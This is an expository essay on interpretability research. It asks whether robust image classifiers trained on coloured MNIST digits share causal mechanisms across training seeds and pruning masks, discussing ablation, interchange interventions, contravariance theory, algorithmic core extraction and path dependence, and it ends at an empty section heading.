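# Whether equally robust neural networks share a causal mechanism across training seeds and pruning masks

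## Equal behaviour, shape cues, seeds and pruning masks

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in the pixels of a picture and outputs a label, such as "cat" or "7". It learns the rule for this during training, which adjusts its weights (the numbers that set how strongly one unit's activity affects the next) until the labels are right on a large set of examples. Two networks can give the same labels with very different weights. Whether they share a mechanism, meaning the internal parts that produce the answer and the causal links among them, is then an open question. It matters most for robust networks, which keep giving the right label when a misleading cue changes, because robustness is often taken as a sign that a network has found the "right" way to do the task.

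### The coloured digits

MNIST is a standard dataset of handwritten digits, stored as grey images of 28 by 28 pixels. Suppose someone gives each of the ten digits its own colour in the training images, so that every 4 is green, every 7 is blue, and colour alone is enough to identify the label. In the test images, the colours are unrelated to the digits, so a 7 may be green.

A network can fit the training images using shape, colour or a blend of the two. *Learning Not to Learn* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2018) represents this as a plane with shape on one axis and colour on the other. Several boundaries in this plane separate the training digits perfectly, so the training data don't determine which one a network learns. Networks tend to rely on colour, which is a shortcut here, meaning a cue that predicts the label in training but not in general. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*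 (2023) describes an experiment in which networks learned the colour of such digits much sooner than their shape.

How strongly a network relies on colour depends on how many exceptions to the colour rule the training set contains. In *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2019) coloured the background instead of the digit and varied the probability that a training image has the colour assigned to its digit. Their ordinary network scored 100% at every setting on test images that followed the colour rule. On test images with random colours, it scored 89.1% when that probability was 0.99, 72.1% at 0.995, 33.4% at 0.997 and 10.4% at 0.999. The last score is about what a network using only colour would get, since with ten colours, one image in ten has its digit's assigned colour by chance. *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations*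 (2022) points out that a high score on randomly coloured images requires classification by shape. Such a score doesn't show which features of the shape the network uses.

The networks can be tiny. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) uses one with two convolutional layers (layers that slide small filters across the image) of 20 and 50 filters, followed by a layer of 500 units and an output layer. With ten outputs, one per digit, such a network has 432,080 adjustable numbers. The example is useful mainly because an experimenter can switch off every filter in turn in an afternoon.

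### The cue-conflict test

Texture is the cue that usually competes with shape in photographs. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos and colleagues tested networks on cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. They concluded that machine recognition relies too heavily on texture.

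Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, explain the scoring. The network puts out probabilities for the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The tester averages the probabilities that belong to each of 16 everyday classes (Indian elephant and African elephant both go into "elephant") and ignores the others. If the top class is "cat", the answer counts as a shape choice. If it is "elephant", it counts as a texture choice, and any other answer drops out. The score is then

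shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

where N_shape and N_texture count the two kinds of choice. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, give figures for ResNet-50, a widely used network. It chose the shape label on 11.7% of the images and the texture label on 48.4%, so its shape bias was 11.7 / 60.1, or 19.5%. Nearly 40% of the images dropped out. When they trained the same design for longer, on images with distorted colours, blur, noise and milder cropping, the shares became 38.3% and 23.3% and the score rose to 62.2%.

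Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that the standard test set holds 1,280 images. They also observe that a network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) uses the same ratio but reports the median over categories, so its scores may differ from those of a paper that pools all the images.

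The same ratio applies to the digits, with colour in place of texture. A green 7 is a conflict image because its shape indicates "7" but its colour indicates "4", the digit that was green in training. Suppose a network classifies 970 of 1,000 conflict images by shape, 10 by colour and 20 as some third digit. Its shape bias is 970 / 980, or 99.0%.

### When two networks behave alike

Two networks are behaviourally equivalent if they give the same outputs, within a stated tolerance, on a stated set of ordinary and shifted tests. Shifted tests break the rule that the training data and ordinary tests follow. For classifiers, the natural measure is the share of images in each test set that the two networks label differently. The networks count as equivalent if that share stays below the tolerance on every set.

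*Explanation is All You Need in Distillation* (Bassi, Cavalli and Decherchi, 2024) shows why the list has to include the shifted tests. In its version of the coloured digits, each digit has its own colour in every training image. The paper compares a network with standard training, a "teacher" trained on randomly coloured digits, and a "student" that saw only the fixed-colour digits but learned to match maps of which pixels influenced the teacher's output. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

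| Network | Training colours | Unseen colours | Swapped colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 100 | 16.93 | 0.18 |
| Student | 99.2 | 98.2 | 98.3 |
| Teacher | 98.6 | 98.7 | 98.7 |

In the last column, each digit has a colour that belonged to another digit in training. On ordinary images, one of the first two networks is always right and the other errs on 0.8% of images, so they disagree on about 0.8%. On swapped colours, they must disagree on at least 98% of images. A reader who saw only the first column would group a colour detector with a shape classifier.

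The student and the teacher are much better candidates for equivalence, but their accuracies don't establish it. On unseen colours they err on 1.8% and 1.3% of images. If their errors overlap as far as possible they disagree on only 0.5%, and if the errors never coincide they disagree on 3.1%. With a tolerance of 1% the verdict could go either way, and the experimenter has to compare the labels image by image. (The teacher is also a deeper network than the student. A clean test of seeds and masks would hold the architecture fixed.)

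Results on photographs are less consistent than results on digits. When Bassi and his co-authors pasted objects onto backgrounds that predicted the label, standard training scored 73.4% with the training backgrounds and 9.8% with misleading ones, a drop nearly as large as on the digits. But when Bahng's group sorted ordinary ImageNet photographs by texture and averaged over the combinations of texture and class, the score fell only from 90.8% to 88.8%. Part of this difference surely comes from the tests, since a planted shortcut is easier to break than a natural one. Two photograph classifiers can therefore look equivalent on a weak shifted test, when a test like the coloured digits would have separated them.

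### What a seed fixes

A computer generates "random" numbers with a fixed procedure, and the seed is the number that starts it. In training, the seed mainly determines the initial weights and the order of the training images. The sequence of weights the network passes through during training is its training trajectory. A different seed gives different initial weights and a different trajectory, even when the images, architecture and training rule are the same.

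Seeds can affect robustness itself. De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, trained networks on digits with coloured backgrounds, with the matching colour on 99.5% of training images. Over three seeds, accuracy on the reshuffled test averaged 75.1%, with a spread of 4.2 points. Experimenters therefore have to measure whether networks are equally robust rather than assume it from a shared training recipe.

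Training details other than the seed also matter. At a probability of 0.997, the same group reports 66.1% for ordinary training, about twice the 33.4% that Bahng's group had reported for the same setting and what is described as the same architecture. Seeds alone are unlikely to explain the gap, because the newer figure has a spread of only 1.7 points. Differences in how the two groups trained their networks seem a more likely cause, so a study of seeds has to keep everything else fixed.

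### What a pruning mask is

Pruning removes weights from a network, usually to make it smaller. The pruning mask is a list of ones and zeros, one per weight, that records which weights are kept. Multiplying each weight by its entry in the mask leaves it unchanged if the entry is 1 and sets it to zero if the entry is 0. Mask density is the fraction of weights that the mask keeps. In the small digit network above, a mask of density 0.1 keeps 43,208 of the 432,080 weights.

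Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, distinguish unstructured pruning, which removes individual weights, from structured pruning, which removes whole channels, blocks or layers. They also describe the lottery ticket procedure, in which the experimenter trains a network, prunes the smallest weights, resets the surviving weights to their initial values and trains again. The mask therefore precedes the final training run and helps to shape its trajectory.

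A mask can also be applied after training. De Moura Matos and co-authors froze the weights of a trained digit network and learned only which filters and units to keep. With matching colours on 99% of training images, the mask removed about 21% of the parameters and raised accuracy on the reshuffled test from 88.9% to 96.1%. The trained network therefore already contained the more robust classifier in some form, and the mask removed parts that had biased its answers towards colour.

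Two pruning masks can differ even when the networks they come from compute the same function. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) demonstrates this with ReLU units, which pass on positive input and block negative input. Multiplying such a unit's activity by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged. Yet one existing pruning method, applied to networks that differed only by such rescaling, kept sets of units whose overlap was 0.35 (units in both sets divided by units in either). Random choice would have given about a third. A criterion based on the effect on the network's outputs kept identical sets. Comparing masks entry by entry is therefore a poor way to compare mechanisms, and the comparison requires some kind of intervention on the running network.

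### Ablation, necessity and sufficiency

Ablation means removing or replacing a component's activity to see what the network can no longer do. In the digit network, one might set 12 of the 50 second-layer filters to zero and test again with reshuffled colours. If accuracy falls from 98% to 15%, those filters look necessary for classification by shape. Removing any 12 filters might do damage, though, so a control helps. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses one when testing circuits in language models, which are subsets of components and connections said to carry out a behaviour. It removes each circuit, of between 3 and 1,976 connections, while leaving the rest of the network running, then compares the damage with that from removing the same number of connections at random.

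To test sufficiency, the experimenter keeps the 12 filters, ablates the other 38 and checks whether the network still classifies by shape. A group of filters can be sufficient without being necessary. For example, if a network has two groups that can each identify the digit without the other, it can lose either one and still identify the digit. A causal core, in the strict sense, is a set of components, or a subspace of activity (a set of directions in the space of possible activity patterns), that is both necessary and sufficient.

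Removing components one at a time can miss such arrangements. In 169,476 ablations over 48 runs, *Circuit Condensation* found at least one interacting pair of connections in every circuit, including circuits of only three connections. This result comes from language models and can't establish whether small vision networks are as entangled, but it is a good reason to ablate groups of filters as well as single ones.

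The effect of removing a filter's activity also depends on what replaces it. A filter's activity may almost never be zero, in which case setting it to zero gives later layers a pattern unlike any they received in training. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) argues against using zeros or average values because the surviving circuit may reflect compensation for the damage rather than the mechanism the intact network uses. It instead uses activity from a slightly altered version of the same input. For example, a filter's activity on a red 3 could be replaced with its activity on a red 5.

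### One interchange intervention

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines an interchange intervention as fixing some of a model's variables to the values they would have on a different input. The input under test is the base, and the input that supplies the values is the donor. The experimenter predicts the model's output on the base after this change.

Take a red 3 as the base and a green 7 as the donor, in a network that classifies by shape.

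1. Run the network on the green 7 and record the activity of the chosen part, say those 12 filters.
2. Run it on the red 3, but overwrite the activity of the 12 filters with the recorded values.
3. Let the later layers compute as usual from this mixture, and read off the label.

The output under the intervention is h(z_S(donor), z_R(base)), where z_S is the activity of the chosen part, z_R is the activity of the rest of that layer, and h is the computation from there to the label. The network answers 3 without the intervention, and should answer 7 with it if the 12 filters carry the shape information that the answer depends on.

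The donor's colour has to be chosen with some care. Had the 7 been blue, its own training colour, then shape and colour would both have favoured the answer 7, and the result could not have told us which of them the filters carry. With a green donor the possible outcomes separate:

| What the replaced part carries | Output of a shape classifier | Output of a colour classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 7 | 3 |
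| Colour only | 3 | 4 |
| Both | 7 | 4 |
| Neither | 3 | 3 |

A colour classifier may well contain shape information that it never uses. Hermann and her co-authors found something similar in ImageNet networks, whose later layers held more shape information than their classifications reflected. Researchers can show that a layer contains information by reading it out, then use an interchange to test whether the label depends on it.

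Replacing the entire layer would always produce the donor's answer, whatever the mechanism, so a successful swap is informative only when the replaced part is small. It also helps to use a green 3 as donor, which should leave the answer at 3. One successful swap is weak evidence, so the experimenter repeats the test over many pairs of images and reports the share in which the output matches the prediction. The replaced part can also be something other than a set of filters, since Geiger and colleagues define interchanges for quantities spread across many units, which may include a direction in the layer's activity.

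All this concerns a single network. Filter 12 in one training run has no particular relation to filter 12 in another, so swapping activity between two networks also requires an alignment map, a transformation that matches one network's internal activity to the other's.

### The three hypotheses

Suppose several digit-classification networks with different training seeds or pruning masks all reach 98% accuracy when the colours are reshuffled, and give the same prediction for each image.

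The *convergence hypothesis* is that such behaviourally equivalent robust networks share a causal mechanism. A new seed or mask may move the mechanism to other filters, but the intermediate steps and their effects would stay the same.

The *contingency hypothesis* holds that the mechanisms of equally robust networks depend on their training trajectories. Two networks may both classify a green 7 as a 7 but use different intermediate steps to do so.

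Under the *shared-core hypothesis*, the networks share a causal core, but the components around it vary. If so, an interchange intervention on the core should work in every network, while the effect of ablating other components would differ between runs.

"Convergence" and "contingency" are descriptive labels, and searching for them will turn up little. Researchers use *universality* when different networks develop the same features or circuits, and *path dependence* when the outcome depends on the course of training. *Degeneracy*, a term from biology, means that structurally different parts can do the same job. *Underdetermination*, from the philosophy of science, means that the evidence fits more than one account. It arises twice with the digits, because we cannot tell from the training images whether a network will use shape or colour, or from its answers, even on shifted tests, how it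 computes them.

Working out a network's mechanism takes a lot of effort, and researchers often do it on one trained copy. If mechanisms vary between training runs, the resulting explanation may not hold for another copy, even one with the same training data and the same scores on every test. Anyone who retrains or prunes the network would then have to check the explanation again.

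## The case that robust networks share one mechanism

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed an early version of the convergence hypothesis, which they called universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They use "feature" to mean a direction in a layer's activity, often a single unit, and "circuit" to mean a set of features and the weights that connect them. Universality was the last of their three claims about neural networks, all of which they described as speculative.

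Olah and colleagues found two kinds of unit in image classifiers trained on photographs, across AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. The first kind, curve detectors, respond to curved edges, each at a particular angle, and together they cover every angle. The second kind respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth patterns on the other, which helps to locate an object against a blurred background. Olah and colleagues also traced how InceptionV1 builds a curve detector, which receives positive weights from simpler detectors whose curves align with its own and negative weights from detectors at opposing angles.

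Showing that the circuits are universal too would require finding the same pattern of weights in other networks. Olah and colleagues had not done so systematically, and they called their evidence anecdotal. They also warned that two units can be highly correlated and still detect different things, such as fur texture and dog bodies. Networks that share curve detectors can probably still base their predictions mostly on texture rather than shape. In the cue-conflict test of Hermann and her co-authors, a ResNet-50, a close relative of one of the four networks, chose the texture label about four times as often as the shape label.

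### Harder tasks leave fewer solutions

Neuroscience offers a general reason to expect convergence. Networks trained only to label photographs also predict the activity of neurons in the monkey visual system, which would be surprising if there were many unrelated ways to recognise objects. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, explain the match with a principle they call contravariance. The harder the task, the fewer networks can do it, and the more alike those networks are likely to be.

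Cao and Yamins call task A harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. The solutions to A are then a subset of the solutions to B, so the principle is a tautology, as they say themselves. The argument rests on two further premises, that a given task is hard enough to leave few solutions and that those few resemble each other in the ways that matter. For object recognition, they support the first premise with the many failed attempts that came before the successful networks. They don't claim that any task has a unique solution. The second premise doesn't follow from the definition. Removing solutions from a set can't increase the greatest distance between any two of them, but it can increase the average distance if the removed solutions lay between the others.

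The argument applies directly to the coloured digits. A network that labels digits correctly under both the training colours and reshuffled colours solves the training task as well, whereas a colour detector solves only the training task. Robust classification is therefore the harder task in Cao and Yamins's sense. To see how much it excludes, suppose that a network follows colour on a share q of the images, follows shape on the rest and never misreads a shape. Colour is right on one reshuffled image in ten, so the accuracy is

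(1 − q) + q/10 = 1 − 0.9q

An accuracy of 98% means that q is at most 2.2%. That rules out the colour-based solutions and most of the blends.

Requiring networks to be robust to reshuffled colours rules out classifying digits by colour, but it leaves every way of classifying them by shape. One network might discard colour in its first layer, while another carries colour forward and cancels it near the output. One might detect loops and line ends, and another might compare the whole outline with a set of templates. Reshuffling the colours doesn't distinguish between these mechanisms, so the requirement doesn't narrow them to a single one.

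Contravariance also gives weaker grounds for expecting digit classifiers to share a mechanism. Cao and Yamins expect easy tasks to have many unlike solutions, and their example is telling two simple geometric shapes apart on a plain grey background. Classifying ten small digits is closer to that than to sorting images into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. But Cao and Yamins mention that network size also constrains the solutions. A network just large enough for its task has little room for alternatives, so by their reasoning pruned digit classifiers should be more alike than dense ones.

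### From matching outputs to matching units

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) turns the principle into theorems. The theorems apply to networks in which each layer computes weighted sums, z, and passes them through a nonlinearity such as ReLU. Two networks are weakly aligned at a layer if a linear map plus a constant turns one network's z into the other's on every input. They are strongly aligned if their units match one to one, up to rescaling.

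Their first theorem concerns networks that are weakly aligned at two successive layers. A ReLU unit's response bends at zero. The next layer inherits the bend if the inputs take the unit across zero and its outgoing weights aren't all zero, in which case Yamins and Nayebi call the unit "used". A linear map can't erase a bend, so every used unit in one network must have a counterpart in the other. Let m be the smallest number of used units with which a network of this architecture can do the task, and d the number of units in the layer. Then

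share of matched units ≥ m / d

If the digit task needed at least 300 of the 500 units in the small network's penultimate layer, the theorem would guarantee that 60% of them match. If it needed only 50, the guarantee would be 10%.

This theorem assumes that the networks are already aligned inside, which is much of what the convergence hypothesis claims. Yamins and Nayebi call the more important result zippering. It assumes weak alignment only at the output, and that both networks are minimal, which roughly means that no unit duplicates what other units do. The networks are then strongly aligned at the earlier layers too, except for a set of weights with zero volume in the space of all weights. The proof works backwards from the output. If two networks produce the same outputs through the same nonlinearity, with no redundant units, then the inputs to the nonlinearity must match, and the same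 reasoning applies one layer earlier. Another version allows a small mismatch at the output, but its guarantee weakens as the error multiplies from layer to layer.

This is the best theoretical argument for convergence, but its premises are demanding. The theorem needs the ten output scores of one network to be a linear function of the other's, which is a stronger condition than equal labels. Minimality is also doubtful, and Yamins and Nayebi leave it to future work to measure how nearly real networks satisfy it. They suspect that m/d is often moderate or high, partly because ImageNet networks are narrow for the number of things they must distinguish. The same reasoning suggests a low ratio for 500 units that must distinguish only ten digits. The exceptional weights have zero volume, which supports convergence only if training doesn't steer networks towards them. Yamins and Nayebi see no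 reason why it would, but they have no proof.

Some measurements on trained networks fit the theory. Yamins and Nayebi reproduce a comparison by Thobani and colleagues (2025) of AlexNet-like networks trained on ImageNet from different seeds. The networks were close to linearly related before each nonlinearity, less so after it, and close again at the next layer. Yamins and Nayebi also cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that harder tasks made the dynamics of recurrent networks (which feed their activity back into themselves) more similar across seeds, even as their weights grew more different. The AlexNet comparison is more relevant to vision, but it measures how well one network's activity predicts another's, not whether the predictable part causes the answer.

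### How to extract a core

*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) adds a causal test in transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Schiffman looks in each network for an "algorithmic core", a causal core that occupies a small subspace and recurs across separately trained networks. It makes sense to look for subspaces because Yamins and Nayebi's analysis of transformers implies that single units have no special status in the main channel that runs from layer to layer.

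The method, Algorithmic Core Extraction, has six steps.

1. Choose a layer with D units, run N inputs through the network and record the layer's activity. Subtract the average over inputs. This gives a table H with N rows and D columns.
2. For each input, calculate how much each of K task outputs would change if each unit's activity changed slightly. These slopes form a Jacobian. Stack the Jacobians into a table J with N × K rows and D columns.
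3. Multiply H by the transpose of J. An entry is large when an input's activity points along a direction that matters to an output. Singular value decomposition, HJᵀ = UΣVᵀ, splits the product into separate patterns and ranks them by size.
4. Keep the r largest patterns, U_r, and turn them back into directions of activity with HᵀU_r. If Q is a set of perpendicular unit vectors spanning those directions, the projector P = QQᵀ keeps the part of any activity vector h that lies in the core and deletes the rest.
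5. Replace h with Ph to test sufficiency, which should preserve accuracy. Replace it with h − Ph to test necessity, which should reduce accuracy to about chance.
6. Describe what the core does, for example by fitting a matrix A that predicts the core's next state from its present one. The eigenvalues of A indicate whether patterns fade, grow or rotate.

In a digit classifier, step 3 would remove a direction for ink colour if the network encoded colour but never used it, because the slopes along that direction would be near zero. It would also remove a direction that could affect the output but never varies between images.

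### Three seeds and a Markov chain

Schiffman's simplest test uses a four-symbol Markov chain, a random sequence in which the next symbol depends only on the present one. Each symbol repeats with probability 0.75 and is otherwise followed by the next symbol in a fixed cycle, so the best possible guess is right 75% of the time and a random guess 25%. Three one-layer transformers with different seeds and 64-dimensional activity all reached 74.8% accuracy.

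Each network had a three-dimensional core. Accuracy stayed at 74.8% with only the core and fell to between 23.7% and 26.1% without it. The three networks had almost unrelated weights, and their cores overlapped no more than random subspaces would. The projector overlap between cores, which is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones, was between 0.027 and 0.031. Two random three-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space overlap by 3/64, or 0.047, on average.

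Canonical correlation analysis gives a very different result. It finds the linear combination of one core's coordinates that correlates best with a linear combination of the other's, then the next-best pair, and so on. For every pair of networks, the first two correlations were 0.999 and the third was between 0.93 and 0.96, averaging about 0.98 (Schiffman puts the average near 0.99). The matrices fitted inside the cores also had nearly the same eigenvalues as the chain. Apart from a trivial eigenvalue of 1, the chain has 0.75 ± 0.25i and 0.50, and the fitted matrices had 0.75 ± 0.25i and values from 0.48 to 0.51.

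Most of this similarity follows from accuracy alone, so it need not mean that the networks converged on one algorithm. To guess well, a network has to distinguish the four symbols. Its average activity for each symbol gives four points, which span at most three dimensions. A linear map plus a constant can carry any four points that don't lie in a plane onto any other four, and canonical correlation ignores such maps. Two networks that cleanly represent the current symbol in a three-dimensional core will therefore have correlations near 1, however they compute their guesses.

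The eigenvalues have a similar explanation. Suppose the core's activity is some linear function M of the present symbol, measured from the average. The next symbol comes from the input sequence, and its expected value is found by applying the chain's transition matrix T to the present one. The best-fitting A then satisfies AM = MTᵀ, so A has the chain's eigenvalues whatever M is. The match reflects the statistics of the sequences Schiffman fed in and needn't reflect any computation inside the networks.

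Schiffman also has a fair answer to the objection that directions selected for their relevance to the task are bound to pass a test of relevance. The extraction ranks directions without using ablation, and the ablation tests can fail, as they did for random three-dimensional subspaces with twelve seeds. The third canonical correlation was 0.95 between extracted cores, 0.45 between cores from untrained networks and 0.16 between random subspaces. (The first two correlations were high even for random subspaces, at 0.89 and 0.65, so they are weak evidence of a shared core.) These controls are good evidence that each trained network has a compact causal core. But testing the convergence hypothesis requires a comparison with an accurate network that uses a different mechanism, and none of the controls provides one.

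### Modular addition

Networks can solve addition modulo 53 in more ways. Sums wrap around at 53 as hours do at 12, so a network can represent a number as an angle and add by rotating. Adding 1 can turn the angle by 1/53 of a circle, by 2/53, or by any multiple up to 26/53, after which the same rotations repeat in the opposite direction. Each of these is a rotational mode, and a network needs only one to do the addition.

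Schiffman trained three two-layer transformers on this task. They memorised the training sums before they began to answer new ones correctly around epoch 800, a delayed jump called grokking. Compact cores formed at the same time. The matrix that best described "add 1" in each core had eigenvalues on the unit circle, which indicates rotation, but the three networks used different modes.

Canonical correlation would reveal this difference, because the positions of points turning at different rates are uncorrelated as a number runs from 0 to 52. No linear map can turn a core with one mode into a core with a different mode, so transferring activity between them would fail. The three seeds all learned to use rotations, but not all the same ones, so whether they share a mechanism depends on how finely one describes it.

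With longer training under weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50 by epoch 20,000, and the number of modes approached the maximum of 26. When Schiffman switched weight decay off after grokking, the cores stayed compact. The penalty favours many modes because it depends on squares. One mode with amplitude 1 incurs a penalty of 1, but ten modes with amplitude 0.1 have the same combined effect with a total penalty of only 0.1. Schiffman derives from the same redundancy that grokking should come sooner with stronger weight decay or a larger modulus, and sweeps with twelve seeds per setting confirmed this.

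In Schiffman's idealised account, the optimal solution is unique and uses every mode, so enough training should remove the differences between seeds. This would support convergence, but for a different reason than the one Yamins and Nayebi give. These networks would become alike by becoming redundant, whereas the zippering theorem requires them to be minimal.

### Six language models

Schiffman also compared six language models that other groups had trained: three sizes of GPT-2, plus LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. The largest has about 260 times as many parameters as the smallest. One task was subject–verb agreement, in which a model should favor "is" over "are" after "The key to the cabinets". The score is the probability that a model favors the plural verb more strongly after a plural prompt than after a singular one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a complete reversal.

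In every model, a single direction controlled the preference. Scores were at least 0.92 with only that direction, between 0.10 and 0.24 without it, and below 0.10 when Schiffman reversed it. Reversing it while a model was generating open-ended text produced phrases such as "they is endowed". The prompts' positions along the models' respective directions also correlated, at 0.92 to 0.97 within the GPT-2 family and 0.62 to 0.94 across families.

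Again, much of this follows from getting agreement right, since any model that does so must separate singular from plural before it answers. All six directions lay at least seven-eighths of the way through their models, close to the output. However, the correlations stayed positive after Schiffman removed the effects of both nouns' grammatical number, so the models have something in common beyond the right answer. That could be difficulty with the same sentences.

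The other task has an intermediate step to compare. To complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a model has to register which name appeared twice. A core at the final word alone was sufficient but not necessary, since scores stayed at 0.80 or higher without it. Schiffman therefore extracted a pair of cores, one at the repeated name and one at the final word, with 16 to 143 dimensions in total. On new sentences and names, keeping only the pair gave scores above 0.99, and reversing either core reversed the answer. Removing both lowered the scores to between 0.53 and 0.69.

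Schiffman then fitted a matrix to predict the later core's activity from the earlier core's, using only undisturbed runs. To test it, Schiffman replaced the earlier core's activity with its activity on a partner sentence that repeats the other name. The matrix predicted 61% to 87% of the resulting change in the later core. A matrix carried over from a different model through linear alignment maps predicted 60% on average, compared with 77% for the target model's own matrix and about 0% for a carried matrix with a shuffled alignment.

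This comparison withstands the objections better than Schiffman's others. It concerns a link between two stages inside a network, and it predicts the effect of an intervention not used in the fit. The carried matrix also removed about half of the error left by the best single fixed direction, so the similarity goes beyond one yes-or-no signal. Still, accurate models may all have to represent the repeated name and then the answer, and linear maps could match those representations even if the models compute them differently. Schiffman also didn't insert one model's activity into another, so the result doesn't demonstrate cross-network transfer. And the models learned from an enormous range of text, where contravariance predicts the most convergence, so we can't assume the result holds for ten coloured digits.

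### What convergence predicts for the coloured digits

If equally robust digit classifiers share a mechanism, each should have a core that passes the ablation tests, and the cores should have about the same number of dimensions. Different circuit sizes at equal accuracy would count against the hypothesis, unless the extra parts duplicate others.

Cross-network transfer is the most direct test. The base image is again a red 3 and the donor image a green 7, but the donor activity is taken from the core of network A and inserted into network B through an alignment map fitted on other images. If the two networks share a mechanism, network B should output 7 about as often as it does when the inserted activity comes from network B itself.

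The Markov chain shows how such a test could succeed even if the networks don't share a mechanism. Averaging the activity for each of the ten digits gives ten points, and a linear map plus a constant can match ten points in nine dimensions to almost any other ten. Transfer near the output might therefore work between any two accurate networks. Earlier layers and differences within a class would test the hypothesis more strictly. If the hypothesis is right, activity from a 7 with a crossbar should shift both networks' output scores in the same way, and both networks should make the same mistakes when the experimenter transfers only part of the core.

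Contravariance also predicts that networks trained on harder tasks will be more alike. Classifiers that must also handle rotated digits and cluttered backgrounds should match each other better than classifiers that face only reshuffled colours. Sparse networks should match better than dense ones, down to the density at which accuracy starts to fall. Supporters of convergence would have to say before the experiment whether classifying ten digits is hard enough to produce it. Otherwise they could blame any failed transfer on the task being too easy.

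## The case that the mechanism depends on the training run

Training changes a network's weights to reduce the error between its outputs and the correct labels, but it doesn't check the network's intermediate steps. If two mechanisms give the same outputs on every training image, the labels don't determine which one the network learns. That may instead depend on its initial weights and the first few batches of images it happened to receive. This is the strongest form of the contingency hypothesis.

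Networks with the same behaviour can have different mechanisms. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two networks of four noisy on–off units. In the first, every unit receives input from the other three, and in the second, the signal passes along a chain. For a given input, both produce the same output probabilities two steps later, so no number of input–output trials at that delay can tell them apart. Recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 for the right network after about 17 trials. However, He and colleagues designed this pair by hand, and the contingency hypothesis also requires ordinary training to reach different mechanisms from different starting points.

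### How an early feature can block a later one

Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. They suggest, as one cause, that a feature learned early can "screen off" the need for another feature that does the same job and can also remove the gradients, or error signals, that would have built it.

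A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a classifier has to tell two digits apart, and either the loops or the overall outline would be enough. Each feature reaches the output through two equal weights, so the score for the correct digit is

s = w_loop² + w_outline²

and its probability is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). Gradient descent on the usual logarithmic loss then changes each weight at the rate

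dw/dt = 2(1 − p)w

Both weights grow by the same factor, which preserves their initial ratio. If the seed sets w_loop to 0.03 and w_outline to 0.01, loops will always contribute nine times as much to the score as the outline. Another seed could reverse these values. Once p is close to 1, the factor 1 − p is close to zero and both weights stop growing, so the weaker feature stays weak. Both networks classify the digits correctly, but one relies mainly on loops and the other on outlines.

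Hebbar and Hubinger describe an extreme of high path dependence, in which training never deletes the circuits that a network learns early, and inspecting the network halfway through training predicts the final network well. At the opposite extreme, later circuits replace earlier ones and every run ends with much the same network. They also describe a mixed case, in which the network could move from one solution to the other but training stops before it does. In that case, the mechanism could depend on the training run even if Schiffman is right to expect that enough training under weight decay removes the differences between seeds.

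Hebbar and Hubinger remained mostly agnostic about which case is closer to the truth. A commenter on their post cited induction heads as evidence against strong path dependence. These heads, which help language models continue repeated sequences, appear suddenly and at about the same point in training across a range of model sizes. Another commenter expected the answer to differ between training processes, which seems right. If so, path dependence in a language model would be weak evidence of path dependence in a digit classifier.

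A feature that forms early in training can also persist after it stops being useful. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) discuss units that respond to only one output class, which had looked promising for interpreting networks. Leavitt and Morcos (2021) found that such units damage performance, and Ranadive and colleagues (2023) traced them to early training. If two digit networks differed only in leftover features like these, they could still share a mechanism.

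### Forked runs and loss barriers

An experimenter can find out when a network's mechanism becomes fixed by forking the training run. Forking means training a network for k steps, copying it, and training both copies to the end on the same images in different orders. The copies share their initial weights and first k steps, so any difference between them must have arisen after step k.

The experimenter then compares the final weights, w₁ and w₂, by testing the networks on the straight line between them:

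w(t) = (1 − t)w₁ + t·w₂, for t from 0 to 1

The barrier is the largest amount by which the error at w(t) exceeds the weighted average of the errors at the two ends. Suppose both copies misclassify 2% of images. If the network halfway between them misclassifies 30%, the barrier is at least 28 percentage points. If no network on the line exceeds 2%, there is no barrier, and the two copies are linearly mode connected ("mode" here means a low-loss solution). The same calculation works with loss in place of error.

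In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and colleagues (2020) forked networks into copies that were trained on the same images in different random orders. Standard image classifiers had barriers between the copies when forked at the start of training, but not when forked a little later. This suggests that image order matters mostly in the early steps, as expected if the mechanism depends on the training run. However, a small network trained on MNIST had no barrier even when forked at step 0, so image order may matter very little for small digit classifiers. The initial weights could still matter, but forks can't reveal their effect because the copies share them.

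Before comparing networks with different initial weights, the experimenter has to match their filters. Renumbering a network's filters, along with their connections, leaves its function unchanged, but averaging the renumbered network with the original would mix unrelated filters and could create a large barrier. Finding the best match is computationally intractable in general, so practical methods find only an approximate one. A barrier that remains after matching may therefore come from a poor match rather than a difference in mechanism.

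### Mechanisms as shared invariances

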